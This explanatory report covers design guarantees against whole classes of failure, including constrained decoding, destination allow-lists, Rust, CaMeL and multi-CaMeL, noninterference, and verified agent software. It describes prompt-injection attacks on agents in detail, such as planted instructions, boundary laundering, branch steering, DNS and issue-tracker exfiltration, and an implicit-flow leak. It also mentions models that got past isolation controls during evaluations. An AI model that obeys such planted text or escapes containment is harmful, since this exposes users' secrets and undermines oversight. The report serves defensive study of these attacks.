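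In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove the same result for every context-free grammar, a type of grammar that can describe nested structures such as JSON. The proof doesn't depend on the model's training, its instructions or the text it has read, so none of these can make a finished output break the grammar.

The guarantee covers only finished outputs. A model limited to three tokens could write `(((`, which is invalid even though each token was allowed. When Collura and colleagues ran five existing constrained decoders on three small models with a limit of 120 tokens, only 88 to 96 per cent of outputs were valid JSON.

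Their own decoder also tracks how many tokens it needs to finish. In the bracket example, two tokens are left after one opening bracket, just enough for `)x`. A second opening bracket would leave one token when three are needed, so the decoder blocks it. The decoder produced valid JSON every time. If it cannot establish that a valid string fits within the limit, it reports this instead of returning an invalid one.

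Commercial services have further exceptions. OpenAI warns that a model may refuse an unsafe request instead of following the format, as does Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values that the model must choose from a fixed list. Its service therefore rules out a narrower class of failures than "every output that breaks the format". *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) also notes that an output in a valid format can still have the wrong content.

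Constrained decoding can also change how often the model produces each valid output. Alpay and Senturk give an example in which the only valid strings are *a* and *ba*. The model starts with *a* 60 per cent of the time and with *b* the other 40 per cent. Without the constraint, it nearly always produces an invalid string after starting with *b*, so *ba* makes up only about 6 per cent of its valid outputs. The constraint allows only *a* after *b*, which raises the share of *ba* to 40 per cent.

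### Proving that a real decoder follows the rules

The short proof assumes that the decoder always identifies the right tokens. This is harder for a real model, whose tens of thousands of tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. One token might contain half of the word "true", and another might contain two closing brackets. Checking every token from scratch would be too slow, so programmers take shortcuts that can introduce bugs.

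In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) verified a published design called GreatGramma using Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They proved that their version is *sound*, meaning that it allows only tokens that can still lead to a valid output, which supports the safety claim. They also proved that it is *complete*, meaning that it allows all such tokens and so doesn't block valid outputs.

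While writing the proof, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published design. To allow an empty output, the design let the output end whenever the program was in its starting state. In one example, the valid strings are *a*, *aba*, *ababa* and so on. After reading *ab*, the program returned to its starting state, so the output could end there even though *ab* is not valid. They fixed this by adding a separate starting state that the program never returns to partway through a string.

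The proof's assumptions are also explicit. For example, every individual character must be a token, and the grammar must have a separator, such as a line break, that can go between any two symbols without changing the meaning. Python may not meet the second condition because its spaces and line breaks carry meaning.

The guarantee holds only if certain parts that the proof does not cover also work correctly, such as the software that applies the decoder's decisions to the model's probabilities. Engineers call these parts the *trusted base*. A proof about one decoder does not apply to a commercial service that runs different code.

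### The destination allow-list

The shopping assistant's ordering tool uses a destination allow-list, a list of the only addresses to which it may send anything. If *L* is the list, the rule is:

send(*address*, *message*) = transmit if *address* is in *L*, otherwise refuse

The tool's decision depends only on the address, so it blocks every message to an address outside *L*, including one that contains the key in a code nobody has seen before. An attacker can reword a malicious page or tell the model to encode the key, but these tactics change only the message.

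In *Silent Egress* (2026), a keyword filter that reads the message triggered in only 23.3 per cent of runs, while an allow-list of permitted destinations blocked every attempt. The allow-list also doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. As *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) points out, restricting destinations can block an attack even after the attacker controls the model.

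The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- **Every message goes through the check.** HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* describes a filter that checks the name of the site an agent connects to, and recommends a separate control for DNS, the system that finds the numerical address for a name. A request to look up a name that contains the key would carry the key to whoever runs the server for that name.
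- **The check compares whole addresses.** One of the malicious pages written by Rahman and Kim used an address that began with the trusted host's name and ended with a different domain. A tool that compared only the beginning would have let it through.
- **The attacker cannot change the list.** If the model can add addresses, a prompt injection can tell it to add one.
- **No outsider can read what arrives at an approved address.** *Egress control for AI agents* warns that an attacker can have the agent write private data in a comment on the company's own issue tracker or in a support ticket. Similarly, if the shop passes order notes to its sellers, a malicious seller could receive the key in a note.

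The last of these assumptions is about the harm more than the mechanism. The tool would work as designed when it sent the note to the shop, but the key would still reach a thief.

An allow-list also blocks legitimate messages. The assistant could not order from a new shop or send a receipt to the user's friend until someone added the address, so Rahman and Kim limit their claim to systems whose destinations are fixed in advance. *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling data flow through an agent, calls an allow-list a sufficient defence when the user's own task names the destination. The paper also requires a check on every tool that can send data or money to someone, even if the task never uses that tool.

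### Memory-safe languages and the Android figures

Programming languages provide much larger-scale evidence that design can remove a class of failures. In C and C++, a mistake can make a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved for an image, or use memory it has already released. Attackers can exploit such mistakes to take control of the program.

Rust, a newer language, gives programmers similar control over memory but prevents these mistakes in ordinary code. Its compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. The compiler also adds checks that stop the program before it reads or writes past the end of an array.

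Google has been writing more of Android in memory-safe languages. Its paper *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) argues for concentrating on new code. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 per cent in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, and dropped below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

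Because the number fell as well as the share, a rise in other vulnerabilities cannot explain the trend. But Google also used other defences during this period, so the trend alone does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the language.

Comparing vulnerabilities per line of code is more direct. Vander Stoep estimates that Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. An estimate based on one finding is uncertain, but even its 95 per cent upper limit, about 0.95 per million lines, is roughly a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. Undiscovered vulnerabilities could matter more than this statistical uncertainty, since people have had less time to search the newer code.

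Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", which permits some operations that the compiler cannot check. An operating system needs such operations to work with hardware and to call code in other languages. The compiler's guarantee of memory safety therefore depends on programmers having written the unsafe blocks correctly. A mistake in one of them can damage memory that the rest of the program uses.

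About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If these lines had vulnerabilities at the same rate as C and C++ code, they would contain about 200. The true number seems much lower, and Vander Stoep suggests several reasons, including that unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks and that reviewers examine them more closely. This is evidence about how carefully people write and review unsafe code, but no proof rules out another mistake in it.

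### Correct by construction

Programmers usually write a program, test it and fix the faults they find. To make a program *correct by construction*, they instead start from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, and build the program in steps that each keep it consistent with the specification. Constrained decoding builds text this way. Each new token keeps the text within the grammar, so nobody needs to check the finished output against it.

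Bhat and colleagues used a similar method on the decoder itself. They wrote a specification for each main component, proved that the component met it, and then proved that the components worked together. They found the bug when they compared one component with its specification.

Programmers can also choose a language or tool in which they cannot express certain faults. *It's time to be right*, an essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives the examples of Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what, and Hydro, a tool for programs that run across many computers. The essay puts memory-safe languages such as Rust in the same category.

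"Correct" here means only that the program meets its specification. If the developer of the shopping assistant puts the wrong address on the allow-list, even a fully verified tool will send orders there.

### Absent, unreachable or caught in time

People use "cannot happen" for claims of different strength, which depend on different things:

| Claim | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard is absent | The part of an agent that reads web pages never holds the key | The key does not reach that part by some other route |
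| The failure is unreachable | No input makes the ordering tool send the key to an unapproved address | The tool's check works, and every order goes through it |
| A safeguard catches the failure before it has an effect | A program crashes before an attacker can exploit a memory error | The safeguard detects every failure in the class and acts in time |

If a design eliminates a hazard, no safeguard has to keep working to control it. To claim that a failure cannot happen, the developer has to show that the mechanism blocking it works for every input. A claim that a safeguard will catch the failure is usually weaker, because something has already gone wrong by the time the safeguard acts.

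Android's one Rust vulnerability illustrates the last case. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and could make a program write past the end of its reserved memory. Android's default memory manager, Scudo, surrounds some blocks of memory with guard pages, which the program is not allowed to access. The faulty code hit a guard page and crashed the program, so an attacker could not have exploited the error. Google fixed it before any public release.

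The crash was much better than letting an attacker take over the program, but it was still a failure. Someone who could send such an image repeatedly might keep crashing an app. Scudo is also optional, so a phone with a different memory manager might not have had this protection.

How the developer defines the failure can determine which of the three claims applies. Even with the allow-list, a malicious page may lead the model to try to send the key to a thief. If the attempt counts as the failure, the tool catches the failure but does not prevent it. The failure is unreachable if the developer defines it as the key arriving at an unapproved address through the ordering tool. The safety case should therefore claim that the tool cannot send the key to an unapproved address, not that nobody can trick the assistant into trying.

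## Design guarantees for AI agents that read untrusted text

An allow-list protects an agent only when someone can list the permitted destinations in advance. An email assistant often has to write to people whose addresses appear only in the messages it reads, and strangers write some of those messages. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text determine its actions.

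### How CaMeL carries out a task

The best-known design is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. It builds on a pattern that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The pattern splits an agent's work between two language models. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and can use tools, while a *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text and has no tools.

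Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles this in four steps.

1. The privileged model reads only the request and writes a plan, which is a short program in a restricted version of the Python language:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", email)
send_email(to=address, text="Our meeting is tomorrow")
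```

2. An interpreter, the software that carries out the program, fetches the email. It attaches a label, called a capability, that records where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
4. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks a policy, which is a rule about the labels. Here the policy allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted. If the user has already approved Bob's address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

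Suppose the latest email comes from an attacker. It tells the agent to forward all the user's invoices, and to give the attacker's address as Bob's. The first instruction fails because the program has no line that forwards invoices, and the quarantined model cannot use tools. The second may put the attacker's address into the program. In Willison's original pattern, the reminder would then go to the attacker. CaMeL's policy check blocks the reminder because the address came from an untrusted email and the user has not approved it.

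*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *control flow integrity* from *data flow security*. Control flow integrity means that the planner alone fixes which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow security means that untrusted text cannot manipulate the values those tools receive. Separating the two models provides control flow integrity whatever the attacker writes, but data flow security depends on the labels and policies.

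### How many attacks it stops, and how many tasks it completes

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack messaging, banking and travel. It hides attackers' instructions in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as eliminating nearly all attacks, with comparable performance on the tasks.

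*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the original evaluation of CaMeL counted two attacks as successful. In the first, the user asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had changed. Debenedetti and colleagues do not consider this one of the attacks CaMeL is meant to stop. In the second, the agent quoted some hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring program wrongly recorded the quotation as a successful attack.

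Later tests found similar results for security but worse results for usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to the benchmark, on all four settings. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. They also switched the policies off to see what separating the planner from the reader achieves on its own.

| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
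|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all four settings | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
| Banking, GPT-5.2, policies on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| Banking, MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |

In the banking tests, the policies stopped the few remaining attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. Garby and colleagues attribute this drop to restrictions so strict that many tasks become impossible. *MetaPermit* (2026) identifies another cause in tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7. The program often fetched the right bills or emails, then ended without giving the user an answer or taking the requested action. Such a run counts as a successful defence, as would a run in which the agent did nothing.

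A high security score also doesn't show how much each part of the design contributed. The banking tests combined 16 tasks with nine attacks, making 144 pairs. In 97 of these, the attack needed a tool that a sensible plan for the task would never use, such as a payment tool when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. Fixing the plan in advance defeats nearly all such attacks without any policy. In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contains the tools the attack needs, so these pairs test the policies.

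With the policies off, one attack succeeded with each model even among the 97 easier pairs. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The model had fixed the program in advance, as the design requires, but the file's contents still determined which actions the program took.

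### What CaMeL does not cover

Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In a passage Willison quotes, they acknowledge that users have to write and maintain security policies. A bad policy can undo the protection. For example, if a policy trusts every address that has written to the user, an attacker can become trusted by sending one email. They also warn of user fatigue, in which people who have to approve dozens of harmless actions may approve a harmful one without reading it.

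CaMeL controls actions, so it does not stop a document from leading the quarantined model to write a misleading summary. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude this kind of attack from their goals. The user might act on the summary, and no policy would apply because the agent only displayed text.

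The same paper describes tasks in which the agent's actions have to depend on untrusted text, such as adding an event to the calendar if an email is a meeting request. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the event, but an attacker can then try to deceive the user.

An attacker can also use untrusted text to choose between actions that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, and demonstrate it on a version of CaMeL that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A plan for visiting a website usually includes a line that closes the cookie notice if there is one. The researchers drew a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site, taking only actions that were in the plan. Policies are hard to apply here because the same "click" might close a notice or delete a file, depending on what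 is on the screen.

Finally, information can leak through side channels, which are routes that the labels do not track. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, demonstrated two such leaks in it. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other used errors that an attacker could trigger.

### Checking the plan before any tool runs

CaMeL checks a tool's policy only when the program reaches that tool. If the last line of a long plan breaks a policy, the agent has already run the earlier lines and may have made changes that someone has to undo. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the whole plan before any tool runs.

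Their software translates the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach and every step between those points. It labels each point with facts, such as which tool the program calls there and whether the tool's inputs come from a trusted source. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a map, then tests rules like this one:

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted)

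AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires a trusted recipient whenever the program sends a direct message. Suppose a plan reads the messages in a channel, gets Bob's address from the quarantined model and sends him a message. The software ranks sources by trust, with text in the plan itself highest and the quarantined model's output lowest. A value calculated from several others takes the rank of the least trusted one. The address therefore counts as untrusted, and the plan breaks the rule when it sends the message. The model checker returns the path that led to the violation, which the privileged model uses to try to repair the plan.

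Rules of this kind can also cover the order of events. An agent that helps a security team might have to get approval before disconnecting a computer, and eventually close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for such an agent and seven plans that each broke one. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL's policies cannot naturally express them, so the result shows what CaMeLoT's rules can describe, but not how often they would prevent harm.

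Some facts are unavailable before the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file when the agent opens it. CaMeLoT can fully reproduce 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, and leaves the rest to CaMeL's own checks. It sometimes blocks a safe plan because it treats a value as untrusted when it cannot determine whether the value is trusted, and because it allows for a loop repeating any number of times.

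CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model picks requirements from a fixed list of types, and ordinary software turns them into formulas. The language model correctly identified the required actions in 88 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. In the other nine, the model checker could have confirmed that a plan met the wrong requirement.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

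In some systems, one agent divides a task among other agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built such a system from three agents and protected each with CaMeL. An orchestrator received the user's request, a database agent retrieved records, and a notification agent sent emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all the job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

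The first two agents followed the same plans they would have followed without the attack. The orchestrator then put the summary into a sentence that asked the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction in the summary and added a line that emailed the details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when another agent receives it.

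No agent broke its own guarantee. The notification agent followed a plan based only on its user's request, but that user was another agent. A safety case therefore cannot conclude that a system is secure just because each of its agents is secure.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that even if every agent in a hierarchy runs CaMeL, some request will put untrusted data into an agent's instructions. The result applies to any hierarchy of at least two agents in which one has a tool that returns untrusted data and agents can pass the results of one call into the next.

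The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions for the receiving agent's privileged model, and the other carries data that this model never sees. The interpreter must refuse any call whose instructions depend on the output of a tool. For example, the orchestrator can tell the notification agent to send "the provided content" to Julie, and it can pass the summary through the data channel. The user's original request and other trusted information then determine every agent's plan.

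To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

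Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The 95 per cent interval for each zero in the table runs up to 0.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 without any defence and multi-CaMeL both have zeros, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might fail against stronger attacks than the benchmark contains. For multi-CaMeL, an argument also supports the test result: no planted text can add an action to the plan, provided the interpreter keeps tool output out of the instructions.

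These tests ran without CaMeL's policies, so even with multi-CaMeL an attacker might influence the data that a permitted action uses. The design also made the agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which agents answer questions about industrial equipment, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85 points. Most of the failures happened because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any data.

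### Noninterference

CaMeL and multi-CaMeL both depend on an interpreter that labels every value correctly. This is harder than it sounds, because one value can reveal another without anyone having calculated it from the other. Garby and colleagues found such a leak in CaMeL, based on an example from the 1970s. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a customer's secret bank balance is above some threshold, and the agent runs a program like this:

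```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(to=outsider, text="rich")
```

The interpreter marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a condition that depends on a secret. The two possible runs go as follows:

| Balance | `tmp` | `rich` | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | False, marked secret | True, marked public | Sent |
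| Not above it | True, marked public | False, marked public | Not sent |

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change `rich`, so the interpreter never marks that variable as secret. The interpreter treats the final condition as public in both runs, and the attacker learns the answer from whether the email arrives.

*Noninterference* excludes such leaks by comparing whole runs of a program instead of following individual values. To protect a secret, two runs that differ only in the secret must give the same public output. To protect an agent from untrusted text, two runs that differ only in that text must give the same trusted output. If *u* is the user's request, *w* and *w*′ are any two web pages, and *T* is the trusted part of the output, the requirement is:

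*T*(*u*, *w*) = *T*(*u*, *w*′)

Language model outputs are partly random, so the definition has to compare probabilities. It also has to cover runs that never finish or that the interpreter stops to prevent a leak. Garby and colleagues allow protected data to affect whether a run finishes, but nothing else. Their test adds up the higher of the two probabilities for each possible output, and the total must not exceed 1.

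For example, suppose an agent's trusted output is either "yes" or "no". With one web page, it gives "yes" in 60 per cent of runs, "no" in 30 per cent and no result in 10 per cent. With another page, the figures are 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The higher figure for "yes" is 60 per cent and the higher figure for "no" is 40 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, so the two pages pass the test. If the agent instead gave "yes" in 40 per cent of runs and "no" in 50 per cent with the second page, the total would be 110 per cent, and the difference would be too large for unfinished runs to explain.

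This definition also limits how much can leak. Let *D* be half the sum of the differences between the two probabilities for each output, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of runs that give no result. Then:

*D* ≤ (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

For the two pages that pass the test, *D* is 10 per cent, which equals the limit. If every run finishes, the limit is zero and the two pages must produce identical probabilities.

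Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved that every program in it has this property, including programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. In LLMbda, every value carries a label, and so does the conversation with the model. The interpreter stops a program that tries to add to a public conversation in code that runs only when some secret is true, because the model's later answers could reveal the secret.

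Before this proof, the argument for CaMeL was an informal one, that the interpreter labels everything that comes from untrusted or secret data, so a policy can always recognise it. This argument did not cover the program with `rich`. To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues had to deal with every rule of the language, and a computer checked the result in Lean. They could not have completed the proof if any rule had allowed such a leak. They also proved that the interpreter that calls the model follows the same rules, so the theorem applies to the software that runs. Debenedetti and colleagues had called formal treatment of CaMeL a "crucial direction" for further work.

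The comparison with CaMeL revealed a second gap, in a retry loop at the edge of what the labels cover. When a program fails, CaMeL can ask the privileged model for another one, and this loop runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked the program can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret. One such fact may not matter, but an attacker who can make the loop repeat could extract the whole secret piece by piece. An agent written in LLMbda keeps its retry loop inside the language. In the agent that Garby and colleagues built, the model tests its program with simulated tools until the program works, and only then runs it on real data.

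Strict noninterference forbids some tasks users want done, such as paying the bill in a file, because the file has to affect the payment. LLMbda therefore lets a program *endorse* an untrusted value, which means relabelling it as trusted. Endorsement lets the text influence trusted actions, as the user intended, but a second theorem shows that endorsement cannot expose secrets, whatever untrusted text the attacker chooses.

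When the agent endorsed values in this way on AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both used the same task, in which the user told the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but cannot do the task. Using the model Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 ordinary tasks with endorsement and 30 without it. The guarantee also depends on developers labeling each source of data correctly and putting the right checks in the tools.

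Multi-CaMeL's guarantee is weaker than noninterference. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that multi-CaMeL lets untrusted text choose between actions already in the plan, which changes what the system does. Their software also inherits CaMeL's difficulty with hidden dependencies. Their argument about instructions is valid if the interpreter recognises every value that depends on a tool's output, but the current interpreter can miss some.

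### Proving the software around the model

Moon and Varshney avoid having to track text by proving a property of only the software that carries out the model's actions. They treat the model as a procedure that might return any action the software accepts, so the proof must show that the software never carries out a forbidden one. The proof therefore does not depend on how the developer trained the model or whether an attacker has taken control of it.

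They applied this to PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. It repeatedly asks a model for the next action and carries it out. The version they verified accepts four kinds of action, under three rules:

- The agent may read files only inside its workspace folder.
- It may call only tools on an approved list.
- It may take no more than a fixed number of steps.

The proof uses two descriptions of the software. An abstract model sets out how safe software would respond to each action, and a more detailed model describes how PocketFlow works. The theorem rests on two assumptions, which have to be proved separately for each system:

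1. In the abstract model, every step obeys the rules for every possible sequence of actions.
2. The detailed model *refines* the abstract one. The two start in matching states. For each step the detailed model can take, the abstract model can take a matching step in response to the same action, and the two end in matching states again. If the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed one.

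The detailed model and the abstract model match at the start of a run. Whatever action the AI returns, the detailed model's step corresponds to a safe step in the abstract model, so it is safe too, and the models still match before the next action. By induction, every step is safe in a run of any length.

One example is the rule that the agent may read only files in its workspace. The list of files it has read starts empty, so it contains no files from outside the workspace. When the model requests a file, the software reads it and adds it to the list if it is in the workspace, and otherwise does nothing. The list therefore never includes an outside file, however many requests a hostile model makes.

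The theorem concerns events inside the model of the software. It applies to a working agent only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the verified interface and appears in the model as an event, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can also run Python code that opens its own network connection, the proof does not cover that connection. An interface that accepts an action as broad as "run this command" could meet every condition of the theorem, but the guarantee would be worth little because a command can do almost anything.

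The trusted base consists of:

- the rules themselves
- the definitions that match the abstract model to the detailed one
- the connection between events in the model and real effects
- the code that turns the AI's text into one of the permitted actions
- Dafny, the programming language and proof checker they used, including its compiler

The AI model, its instructions and its training are not on the list. The proof does not cover faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from such faults. Because the rules concern actions, the proof cannot show that the agent's answers are true or honest.

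The researchers verified PocketFlow with two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the agents. It then translated the verified code into Python. When the researchers tested the Python version with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. They acknowledge that no formal proof connects their detailed model to the running program in matters such as timing or simultaneous operations.

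Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. The model that wrote the safety rules could not see the code, because it might otherwise have written a specification that merely described what the code already did. For comparison, Moon and Varshney also ran the process with the code visible. The document agent kept a list of documents it had read, but the specification template had a list only for tool calls. When the code was hidden, the model recorded the documents in the tool-call list, so the rule about approved items applied to them. When the code was visible, the model identified the mismatch and left the tool-call list empty.

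The second specification still stated that every item on the list was approved. The list was always empty, so this was true, but it did not restrict which documents the agent read. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications. Moon and Varshney conclude that the process also needs to check that each rule applies to something the agent can do.

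Even a rule that applies may be weaker than it sounds. In the published proof, a file counts as inside the workspace if its path starts with the workspace's path. If the workspace is `/work`, the path `/work/../private` passes this check but leads outside the workspace, because two dots mean "go up one folder". Unless other code resolves such paths before the check, the agent could read a private file without breaking the rule that Dafny verified.

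## When a claim of total elimination says too much

The rule verified in the proof about PocketFlow checks only how a file's path begins, so summarising the proof as "the agent cannot read files outside its workspace" would overstate it.

A claim that a control eliminates a class of failures can be stronger than its support in six ways. The class may be narrower than the reader assumes, an assumption may fail in use, the specification may be wrong, or the running system may differ from the one in the proof. The control may also move the failure to another class, or its developer may have observed no failures and claimed that none can happen.

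### A class narrower than the reader assumes

Legal research companies sell tools that search a database of real legal documents and pass the relevant ones to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) collected the companies' claims about it. Casetext described the method as "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters said that it avoids them, and LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

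Magesh and Surani then tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each tool hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, less often than GPT-4 did as an ordinary chatbot.

LexisNexis's guarantee concerned citations. If a hallucinated citation means a reference to a case that does not exist, a tool can avoid all of them by printing only references from its database. The tool could still misstate what a real case decided, or cite a case that does not support the point being made. The guarantee and the measured error rate could both be right, because they concern different classes of failure. But a lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement will probably take it to describe the answers as a whole. Thomson Reuters's wording was broader, so it cannot be defended on the ground that it covered only citations.

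Newer tools may make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, but they can still give a wrong answer with a real citation. A buyer can find out how narrow a claim is by asking the seller for the most similar failure that the claim doesn't cover.

### Two searches for bugs in verified software

Verified software has a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification. When researchers find bugs in such software, they can see what the proof did not cover.

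*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The proofs mainly concern the protocol, which is the set of rules the servers follow to keep their copies consistent. Unverified code, called the shim layer, connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

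The researchers read the code and ran the systems under difficult conditions, for example by duplicating or reordering network messages. They found 16 bugs.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers. One of them, CompCert, has a proof that covers most of the translation from C into machine instructions. The researchers used a tool called Csmith to write random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran all the versions. If the results differed, at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in the compiler LLVM and 79 in GCC.

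| Where the bugs were | Three distributed systems | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified core | 0 | 0 |
| Unverified code around the core | 11 | 6 |
| Specification | 2 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | None found |

The table leaves out a handful of inputs that crashed CompCert, because Yang and colleagues do not say which part was at fault.

### An assumption that fails in use

Chapar is supposed to ensure that anyone who sees the effect of an event can also see its cause. If one person posts a question and another answers it, a third person who sees the answer should also be able to see the question. The published method that Chapar follows assumes that the network delivers every update reliably. But Chapar's servers exchanged updates using UDP, a protocol that can lose a message or deliver it twice.

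Fonseca and colleagues showed what happens when the network duplicates a message:

1. The first user stores "NA" under a certain name, then replaces it with "Request".
2. The second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name.
3. The network delivers the first user's original message again, and one server puts "NA" back.
4. The third user reads "Reply" from that server, looks for the request and finds "NA".

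When a message was lost, users of the server that missed it never saw the update, and could also miss later updates that depended on it.

Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They were right, but the network they chose does not behave that way in ordinary use, so the guarantee is worth little.

Verdi's shim layer had similar bugs. It could only handle a client's request that arrived in one piece, so a request that arrived in two could crash the server. It also erased the old copy of its data before saving the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layers could make a server crash or hang, which is a serious failure for systems meant to keep running when something goes wrong.

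AI developers often assume that they have isolated a model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations. The safety case based on debate puts its research agent in a data centre with no outside connection. A developer using that argument would need evidence that the isolation holds against the particular agent inside.

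### A specification that is wrong

A fault in the specification can let a faulty program pass verification, as with IronFleet's server. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a client may repeat a request if it receives no answer. If the request is to add £10 to an account, the server should recognise the repeat and add the money only once.

IronFleet's server recognised repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of the program, which still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that the combination allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

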